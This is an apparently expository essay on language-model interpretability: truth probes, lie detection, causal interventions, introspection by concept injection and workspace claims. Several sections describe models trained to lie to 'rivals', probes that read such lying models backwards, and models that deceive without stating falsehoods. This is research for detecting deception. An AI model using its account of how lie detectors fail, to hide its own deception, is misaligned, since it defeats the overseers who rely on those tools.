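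They accepted that more varied training data would probably help but doubted that it could solve the problem. A probe has to be trained on statements that people can label with confidence. For these statements, "true" nearly coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by the scientific community", so a probe that tracked either of those properties would score about as well as one that tracked truth. Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives, for instance by adding popular misconceptions to the training data. To rule them all out, they would need reliable labels for disputed statements, where people would most like to consult a model's beliefs.

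Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p and q, training tries to minimise

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The penalty is 0.16 for the pair 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for the pair 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore drives the probabilities towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is, so the method can't measure degrees of belief.

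Burns and colleagues often reported accuracies above 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, the penalties were tiny, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it. A probe that detects "not" satisfies both terms of the formula. Levinstein and Herrmann agreed that disguising the negation better might prevent this, but other properties would also satisfy the formula. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1.

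*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this criticism influenced later research. In 2024 Marks and Tegmark built new sets of statements to address the failures, and changed a model's activations to see whether its answers would change.

### When the truth and the answer coincide

A similar problem arises when researchers train a truth probe only on occasions when the model answers honestly. The true answer is then also the one the model is about to give, so researchers can't tell from the labels which of the two the probe tracks. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, designed a game in which the two answers differ.

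Each prompt states that an access flag is set to 0 or 1, and then someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model has to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes from trial to trial. If the model plays perfectly, there are four cases:

| | The model will answer "1" | The model will answer "0" |
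|---|---|---|
| "1" is true | Ally | Rival |
| "0" is true | Rival | Ally |

With allies, a score that tracks the flag and a score that tracks the coming answer are the same. With rivals, they are opposites.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small Google model, by rewarding it for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied to rivals on every trial tested. Jayabahu then trained a truth probe only on trials with allies and tested it on trials with rivals. The probe's score, AUROC, is the fraction of pairs it ranked correctly, like the concordance in Smolin and Wilder's study, so guessing gives 0.5. At the last layer, the probe averaged 0.006 over three training runs, which means it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

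A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation is +1 when the flag is 1 and −1 when it is 0, while another is +3 when the model will answer "1" and −3 when it will answer "0". On trials with allies, the pair is always (1, 3) or (−1, −3). Ordinary training gives the larger activation more weight, so w might be (1, 3). When the flag is 1, the score is then 1 + 9 = 10 with an ally but 1 − 9 = −8 with a rival. Adding rivals to the training data pushes w towards (1, 0), which ranks all four cases correctly because the first activation always matches the flag.

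Jayabahu's backwards probe scored 0.006 for truth, which is also a score of 0.994 for the answer that the game prescribes. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, though someone who took the probe for a truth detector might conclude that it does. Other researchers have reported truth probes falling below chance on deceptive models, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that their results have the same cause.

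Probes trained on allies don't always rank the flags backwards. Two other models in the study learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the flag was, and the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on them. Even in the models where the probes did rank the flags backwards, probes at earlier layers often ranked them correctly. This would make sense if the coming answer becomes more prominent near the model's output, as in the toy example.

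The successful probe also has limits. It had about twice as many training examples as the other one, and it needed examples of lies labelled with the true answer, which nobody has for a model not yet caught lying. The prompt also states the flag, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model must work out the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. A probe trained on both allies and rivals was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that the model had worked out the answer. But no model in the study lied reliably in this version.

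Jayabahu compares the result to one that Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024. They found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a feature that depends on whether the statement is negated, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. This probably explains some of Levinstein and Herrmann's failures. In both cases, the remedy was to include training examples that have one property without the other, which is possible only if somebody has thought of the second property.

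### One probe for every condition

Researchers often want to know whether a new prompt or further training has changed what a model represents. If they train a new probe each time, a difference in scores may come from the probes rather than the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 15 instructions about how to treat rivals. For each instruction, Jayabahu trained a new probe on trials with allies and tested it on trials with rivals, where the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained under one reference instruction and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under the other 14. Under one instruction, the new probe and the frozen probe both classified every test trial with an ally correctly, but with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

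Using a frozen probe ensures that a difference doesn't come from training different probes. But a frozen probe can miss the same information if the model carries it in a different direction under the new condition. A frozen probe from the game with a stated flag fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to work out the bit, although new probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting results from both frozen and new probes.

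Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used frozen "belief probes" on models that they had trained on documents about an invented world. The probes separated real things from fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84 on the original Qwen3-14B, an open model, and 0.65 after the usual form of this training. The model may have become less clear about what is real, or the probes may no longer have fitted it. The model's answers support the first explanation, since it gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3% before the training.

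However, the two kinds of measure differed in the details. In its answers, the model gave invented things much more credit than before. On the probes, the average for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%, while the average for real things fell from 76% to 60%. Both measures show that the model separates real from invented things less well, but if they measured a single belief, they should also agree on whether the model's assessment of real things or of invented things changed more.

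### Labelling lies

To build a lie detector, researchers have to decide which replies to label as lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. This defines "lie" only by instructions and answers. As Williams and colleagues explain, philosophers usually say that a liar doesn't believe the statement, and that deceiving also requires an intention to make someone believe something false. A probe can predict labels based on instructions and answers very well without detecting any belief or intention.

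In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. The probes also worked well on other cases of deception, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Jayabahu points out that the training label describes the instruction, not the reply. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no value for the flag, so none could be a lie, and probes of this kind still separated the two instructions. Such probes may still detect lies elsewhere, but separating the instructions isn't enough to show that they do.

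In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to test lie detectors on models that believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney trained 13 models to lie and looked for the hidden belief in their written reasoning and in their behaviour on new tasks. According to a summary of the paper, most existing models trained to lie don't meet this standard. Among 31 models that lied because of a prompt, all the detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained liars, the probes did much worse, and only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. But Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning, which partly explains the judge's success. Cronbach and Meehl had the same difficulty with tests of anxiety, which they couldn't check against an independent standard.

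Probes should also be compared with simply asking the model. The AI company Anthropic reports that when it asked models whether their own statements were truthful, their answers separated lies from true statements with an average AUROC of 0.82, even though it had trained some of them to lie. Its best method, which also relied on asking a model, reached 0.88. However, Anthropic had not trained the models to defend their lies, so asking may not work on a model that maintains a lie when questioned.

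Even a probe that correctly classified every statement as true or false would miss some deception, because a statement can mislead without being false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive this way.

### From information to representation

In Jayabahu's game, a probe can read the flag from the activations, so they carry information about it. But smoke carries information about fire without representing it in the way that a belief represents the world. In 2023 the philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

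- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. A successful probe is enough to meet the first condition. A statement that is equally likely to be true or false has one bit of uncertainty. A probe's average loss in bits can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If a probe assigns 80% probability to the correct label for every new statement, its loss is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits, so the activations carry at least about 0.68 bits of information about truth. Jayabahu's backwards probe would also show that the activations carry information about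 the flag, because anyone could reverse its scores.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the need for the second condition with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice. The forecasts depend entirely on that advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and won't use them when he buys shares. In the same way, a probe may extract accurate probabilities from activations that the model uses quite differently.

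Harding's test for whether a model uses information in its activations is to reduce that information, change nothing else, and see whether the model does its task less well. Nobody knows in advance how the model uses its activations, so she requires the change to reduce the information available to every probe that might plausibly resemble the model's method, such as small linear ones. Changing nothing else is also hard. In "The man with the children ___ at us", the language model BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it relies on information about which nouns are singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same activations may carry information about how the words fit together, and damaging this could also make BERT's predictions worse.

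Harding wants the third condition because a representation should help to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if something in the model can misrepresent the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against Harding that a test for representation doesn't need this condition, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

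Another problem is deciding what makes a state wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a model that writes something false may still be predicting the next word well, and so may not be wrong by its own standard. Harding takes the standard from a task the researcher specifies. This is enough to explain why BERT failed at grammar, but someone asking whether a model has false beliefs of its own will want a standard that doesn't depend on the researcher's choice.

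The possibility of error also matters for training probes. A probe trained on true labels is trained to match the facts, even where the model is mistaken, so it loses accuracy whenever it correctly reads a false belief. Goldstein and Levinstein note a similar problem with Dretske's definition of information. Under that definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is certain to be so, which means that no state can carry false information. A researcher who wants to read beliefs should therefore test the probe on cases where the model is consistently mistaken, to see whether its output matches the model's belief or the facts.

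### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim to read a model's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active doesn't show whether a model represents killing humans or not killing them. Even finding the whole proposition wouldn't show whether the model expects it or wants it.

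Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which one system records another's attitudes as they change. In a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974, when he asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a language model.

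Probes are a slow way to make such a log. Each proposition usually needs its own probe, and training it requires knowing when the proposition is true, so the log could contain only propositions that somebody had thought of beforehand. Feng and colleagues reduced the work by training one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together they can read a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only in a small artificial world.

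Sparse autoencoders do not need labelled data. They are small networks that re-encode a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, one such list had 34 million entries, and just under half seemed to have a recognisable meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of these seem to represent concepts rather than propositions, and some may not even represent concepts. For example, one entry is active when the model flatters people, which a model can do without having the concept of flattery.

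It is also hard to know how to word an entry in the log. Chalmers discusses a small network trained on the board game Othello, from which researchers tried to read propositions such as "there is a black disc on e4". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for black and white discs were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. The two descriptions are equivalent to anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that no direction in the activations corresponds to the state of a square. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is well defined only for a particular model, layer, property and set of data.

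Some people will object that a language model has no mind, and so no beliefs or desires to log. Chalmers replies that researchers can log "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of raising it to 70. This avoids the dispute, but readers of the log have to remember that "goal" implies much less here than it would about a person.

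A model's attitudes, such as expecting or wanting something, may be the hardest thing to read. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs on statements they know to be true or false, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals. The activations might carry the same information about a proposition whether the model expects it, wants it or is only supposing it. Chalmers thinks that a system that wants something will generally do what it believes will achieve it. To tell a goal from an expectation, a researcher therefore has to find out how changing the state would change the model's behaviour.

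## Changing a state inside the model to see what it does

A probe can show that a pattern in a model's activations correlates with something the model does, but not that the pattern has any effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example. If researchers can predict from the activations at one layer whether a model will refuse a request, they can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer produces the refusal. An earlier layer might have encoded that the request mentions a weapon, and this might separately cause both the pattern and the refusal. Changing the pattern would then not change what the model does.

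Joshi and colleagues sort such questions with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association questions are about whether the pattern and refusal occur together. Intervention questions are about whether changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses. Counterfactual questions are about a single case, such as whether a model that answered a particular prompt would have refused it if the pattern had been different. We can't settle an intervention question with a correlation, or a counterfactual one with an average effect over many prompts.

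### Adding, removing and swapping

Adding a direction to the activations, often called steering, is the simplest intervention.

Removing a direction, or ablation, means subtracting whatever the activations have along it. In the toy model, the activations (2, −1, 4) have 4.4 units of the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), so removing it gives:

(2, −1, 4) − 4.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.64, −1, 0.48)

The new position along the direction is −0.384 + 0.384, or zero. If a researcher sets the position to zero for every input, the model can no longer use differences along that direction at that layer.

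To swap activations, a researcher runs the model on one input, called the source, and records some of its activations. While the model processes a second input, called the base, the researcher replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones and lets the computation continue. Adding or removing a direction can put a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Swapped activations come from an ordinary input, though they may never have occurred together with the base run's other activations.

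### A worked swap

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. Someone claims that it first computes a + b, holds the result in a certain group of activations, and then adds c. This claim amounts to a simple model with one inner variable, S:

S = a + b, and output = S + c

For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If we replace the base's S with the source's, the simple model gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher copies the group of activations from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network also outputs 12. If it still outputs 6, the copied activations made no difference to this answer. If it outputs 15, the group probably carries information about c as well.

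Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler model of it. In this case, it requires the network to give the predicted output for every pair of base and source inputs. One correct answer of 12 is weak evidence, because each number in the source happens to be 3 more than the number in the base. A group of activations that held b + c, or a + c, would also give 12. Another source input tells them apart:

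| What the group of activations holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 11 + 1 = 12 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| a + c | 10 + 2 = 12 | 14 + 2 = 16 |

The researcher also has to say how the activations correspond to S. This mapping can't be arbitrarily complicated, because an unrestricted mapping can make a network fit any algorithm.

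### What a change in behaviour can show

Neal Miller could make a rat drink by injecting it with salt solution, but this didn't show that a rat drinks for the same reason after a day without water. Steering has the same limitation. Suppose the adding network has an activation that feeds into the output but is zero for every input. Setting it to 5 raises the answer by 5, although the network never uses it.

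To find out whether a model uses a quantity when it runs normally, a researcher has to remove the quantity's normal values or swap them between inputs. Removal may damage something else, as in Harding's test with BERT. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may have reached the same answer another way. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers often find one set of components that is sufficient to change a behaviour and then call it "the" mechanism, which implies that the behaviour depends on it alone.

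Even when a model does use a quantity, the name researchers give it can be wrong. If b is 2 in every input anyone tries, no swap can show whether the adding network holds a + b or a + 2. Psychological names carry much more surplus meaning than "a + b" does. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) studied jealousy in eight models using pairs of short stories. In one story, for example, the main character did badly while a peer excelled. From the differences between paired stories, they extracted directions for the peer's superiority and for how much the activity mattered to the character's sense of self. Adding or subtracting these directions changed the models' judgments of jealousy. As a control, they included the day of the week, which should have nothing to do with jealousy.

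These results support a claim about how models judge jealousy. But Shou and Guan also conclude that researchers can detect and suppress "toxic emotional states" in models. A reader can judge that a character in a novel is jealous without feeling jealous. Similarly, a direction that changes a model's judgments of jealousy might not change how the model treats its own rivals.

### Reporting an injected concept

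Language models often describe what is going on inside them. Their training text contains many people describing their own inner states, so a convincing description is poor evidence that anything inside the model matches it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by putting a known concept into a model's activations and then asking the model about it.

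Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, made a direction for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For "dust", he asked the model "Tell me about dust", recorded the activations just before its reply, and subtracted the average for other words. In the main experiment, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added one of the directions at a single layer while the model read the question and replied.

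Another language model graded the replies, counting a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, identified the concept, and made the claim before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best of the nine models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect a thought. Choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the results may inflate the 20% slightly, but a model that was guessing would hardly ever name the right word.

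The model failed on most trials. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even though the concept affected its reply, as when Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he injected a concept more strongly, the model often stopped answering the question and talked about the concept instead.

Lindsey tested two mundane explanations of the successes. The first was that injecting anything might make a model more likely to say yes. He injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. The second was that the injection might make the model tend to talk about dust, for which claiming to detect a thought about dust would be an easy way. He changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing,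 which gave it another way to bring up dust. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. First, a model's description of its state must be accurate. Second, it must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Third, the influence must be internal, which rules out a model that works out its state by reading what it has already written. A car's oil-pressure light can meet these three conditions, but people don't consider it introspective. Fourth, the description must come from an internal representation of the state itself. A model pushed towards the word "love" might write "I am thinking about love" without having represented anything about its own state until the word appeared.

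Lindsey says that his experiments don't demonstrate this last condition directly. The yes-or-no question gives some indirect evidence for it, because being more likely to say "dust" doesn't in itself make the model more likely to say "yes", so something in the model must turn the disturbance into a "yes". But that mechanism could be fairly simple. One process might respond to any activations that don't fit the context, while the injected concept separately makes its own word more likely when the model has to name the thought. The results with random directions fit this explanation. At a high enough strength, the model claimed to detect them on 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named followed no discernible pattern.

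The experiments therefore tested one part of what "introspective" means, and found that a concept placed in a model's activations can sometimes cause the model to report that concept correctly by an internal route. The word also suggests that the model observes the state as its own, and does so even when nobody is injecting anything. The prompt had told the model to expect injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. The model also called one injected thought "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that such details may be made up. He takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

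Another of his experiments is closer to what models ordinarily do. He asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, "bread", into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", it usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected "bread" into its activations while it read the sentence, it was more likely to answer that the word was intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting "bread" only after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer apparently depends on its earlier activations. The injection had the strongest effect at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1, while the detection of injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through. "Introspection" may therefore refer to several mechanisms, as "hunger" seemed to when Miller's measures disagreed.

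### A workspace borrowed from neuroscience

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness, and we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

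To find what a model could say, they first calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect its chances of writing each word in its vocabulary, then or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. This gave them one direction for each word at each layer. Their "J-space" is the set of patterns that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations at any layer.

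To intervene, they measured how much of the activations lay along two of the directions and exchanged the amounts. If the activations contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", they would contain 1 and 5 afterwards, with everything else unchanged. When a model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties that researchers associate with conscious information in people:

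| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People can report it | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap its choice for another | Across 14 categories, the new item was among the five likeliest answers on 88% of trials |
| They can call it to mind | Ask the model to think about citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" was the strongest reading at several layers |
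| They reason with it | Swap an unspoken middle step, such as "spider" | The answer changed to match on 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model |
| They can use it for many purposes | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents | With months, animals and numbers included, 76 of 192 swaps gave the matching answer |
| Much processing goes on without it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" in questions about a Spanish passage | The model named a French author when asked for one who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish |

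The word "Spanish" was about as readable in the J-space when the model continued the passage as when it answered questions about the language. Only the swap showed that the model's answers depended on this representation and that its continuation did not.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space affects the model's answers more than other parts of the activations do. They used a different method to make probes for unspoken middle steps, then split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for about 10% to 15% of a typical probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to match on 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer to match on 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-space readings at their ordinary values. So most of what the probes captured about the middle step had little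 effect on the answer except through the J-space. This is good evidence that the models use these patterns in ordinary reasoning, at least on short factual questions.

The name "global workspace" implies more, because in the theory specialised modules compete for entry to the workspace, which sends information back to them through recurrent connections. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found all this, since a language model has no obviously separate modules and each piece of text passes through its layers only once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels in their commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). But they say that nobody has fully demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In later analyses,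 the J-space did quickly settle on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and the researchers think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms, and the strongest is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace. The researchers aren't convinced that there is a unified stream. Gurnee and colleagues chose directions for their effects on what a model writes, so we should expect the directions to have large effects inside the model too, even if each works through a separate mechanism.

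Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* attacks the J-space as an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the J-space to detect consciousness, but the claims in the table could have turned out false. Anthropic's publicity invites some of the criticism. In a summary of the research, Anthropic writes that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when researchers prevented it from using its J-space, while the paper claims only that the model struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

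### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

If replacing a model's internal state for "France" with the one for "China" changes its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, those answers have a common inner cause. The philosopher Martin Davies based a definition of tacit knowledge on common causes of this kind in 1990, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models.

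A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule as a statement and looks it up. It conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to "pointy ears mean a cat" and to "slitted pupils mean a cat", because the cats in its pictures have both features. Tacit knowledge falls between conformity and explicit knowledge. A single inner state causes all the responses that fit the rule, but the system doesn't store the rule as a statement.

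Suppose a model correctly answers ten questions that depend on where the Eiffel Tower is. It may have ten separate associations, or one state that causes all ten answers. We can't tell which from the answers alone, just as we couldn't tell from the answers of Block's machine that it was using a table. But changing one entry in a table would leave the other nine answers the same, while changing a common cause should change all ten. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the tower in Berlin. The edited model also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

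Davies didn't think neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding argues that language models can, and treats results such as Meng's as preliminary evidence that some do. The edit is more informative than a correlation between answers, but it may have added a new association that overrides the old one. In that case, it shows that one state can cause many answers, but not that one did before the edit. Joshi and colleagues also cite evidence that edits can fail when someone rewords the question, so the common cause may affect fewer answers than "knowing where the tower is" suggests.

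Budding acknowledges that it is disputed whether such a state counts as knowledge, since knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require a concept of a capital. The state is a hypothetical construct by the 1948 tests, because ten correct answers don't guarantee a common cause.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models. Readers could take roughly half of them to claim more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". Some of these verbs may be no more than a habit of the field. For refusal, their advice comes to something like this:

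| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about refusal | A probe predicts refusal on new prompts |
| Changing this direction can change refusal | Steering changes how often the model refuses, compared with no steering or with steering along other directions |
| The model uses this direction when it refuses | Removing or swapping its ordinary values changes refusal, and general damage doesn't explain the change |
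| The model refused this prompt because of this direction | The same prompt, run again with only this direction changed, gets an answer |
| This is the only mechanism of refusal | Tests rule out other routes to the same behaviour |
| The direction is the model's judgment that a request is harmful | It has the effects such a judgment should have, on new kinds of request and in other tasks, and few other effects |

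Joshi and colleagues regard claims about a single prompt as especially hard to verify. In one respect, such claims are easier to verify for a language model than for a person, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices and change one thing. But it is still hard to decide what counts as one thing. If the researcher removes a direction at one layer, later layers may compensate. The researcher then has to choose whether to let them compensate or hold them at their values from the original run, and the two choices can give different answers.

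Neel Nanda and colleagues have argued that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks, without requiring a correct account of the model's internals, a position close to instrumentalism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task justifies trusting a method elsewhere only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail on others. For example, a company that relies on a steering direction to make a model refuse harmful requests nobody has tried before needs to know whether the direction reflects a judgment of harm or a reaction to certain words. It doesn't need to know this if it only wants refusals on prompts it has already tried.

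## When several internal explanations fit the same model

To find out whether a direction in a model's activations reflects a judgment of harm or a reaction to certain words, researchers need evidence that fits only one of the two explanations. An explanation is identifiable when the available evidence singles it out from its rivals. Correlations between test scores often don't single one out, since Spearman's general factor and Thomson's bonds can predict the same correlations. The same problem can arise when researchers can read every number inside a network, even one with only two activations.

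### Two hidden numbers

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x = (x₁, x₂), and multiplies them by a table of weights W to get two hidden numbers, h = Wx. It then multiplies each hidden number by its weight in a list v and adds the results to get the output, y = v·h. Let the rows of W be (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that the hidden numbers are the sum and the difference of the inputs. Let v be (2, 1). For the inputs 5 and 3, the hidden numbers are 8 and 2, and the output is 2 × 8 + 1 × 2 = 18.

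Now take any 2×2 table A that has an inverse, A⁻¹, which undoes its effect. Replace W by AW and v by vA⁻¹. The hidden numbers change from h to Ah, but the output stays the same because A⁻¹ cancels A:

(vA⁻¹)(AW)x = vWx

Here are the original network and two others made from it in this way, with the inputs 5 and 3:

| Rows of A | Hidden numbers | What they are | New v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
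| No change | 8 and 2 | The sum and the difference | (2, 1) | 16 + 2 = 18 |
| (½, ½) and (½, −½) | 5 and 3 | The inputs themselves | (3, 1) | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 18 and 10 | The answer, and twice the first input | (1, 0) | 18 + 0 = 18 |

All three networks output 3x₁ + x₂ for every pair of inputs, so nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour. Someone with the weights could tell them apart, but might still be unsure whether the second network represents the sum, because its two hidden numbers add up to 8 but neither of them is 8.

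Swapping activations doesn't settle the matter. Suppose someone claims that the second network, like the first, uses the sum and the difference. With 5 and 3 as the base inputs and 2 and 2 as the source inputs, replacing the sum of 8 with 4 and keeping the difference at 2 should give 2 × 4 + 2, or 10. In the second network, the hidden numbers with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2 are 3 and 1, and the output is 3 × 3 + 1, which is also 10. The claim therefore passes if a combination of hidden numbers can count as the sum, but fails if only a single hidden number can, because copying either one from the source gives 9 or 17.

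Most networks also contain non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which rule out most choices of A. But researchers still have to decide what may count as the place where a network represents something.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

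*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models has the same problem. In one demonstration, an untrained BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Many features of its activations seemed to correlate with whether a sentence was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but some successes of this kind aren't due to chance. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can find a difference between "wonderful" and "awful" even though the network hasn't been trained.

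The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with randomised copies of itself, not just with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B copies with random weights and counts the number, T, that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which is small when random copies rarely do so well, is

p = (1 + T)/(1 + B)

If none of 20 copies does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies, it can be as low as 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test, with 100 copies, to three kinds of probe:

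| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | Every layer of trained BERT does much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | Trained BERT does better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| The location of a named place | Pythia-160m, a small language model, does much better | The last layers are clearly better |

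For locations, the random copies kept the trained model's initial lists of numbers for each word and randomised only the later layers. The initial lists alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers preserved it or raised it slightly.

A layer that fails the test may still carry the information, because the test only measures whether trained weights make it easier to read than random ones do. Comparing with something else, such as a partly trained network, would test something different. A finding that passes may also have several explanations, because showing that random weights wouldn't produce the same result doesn't identify what the trained weights do.

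### Counting the explanations of a small network

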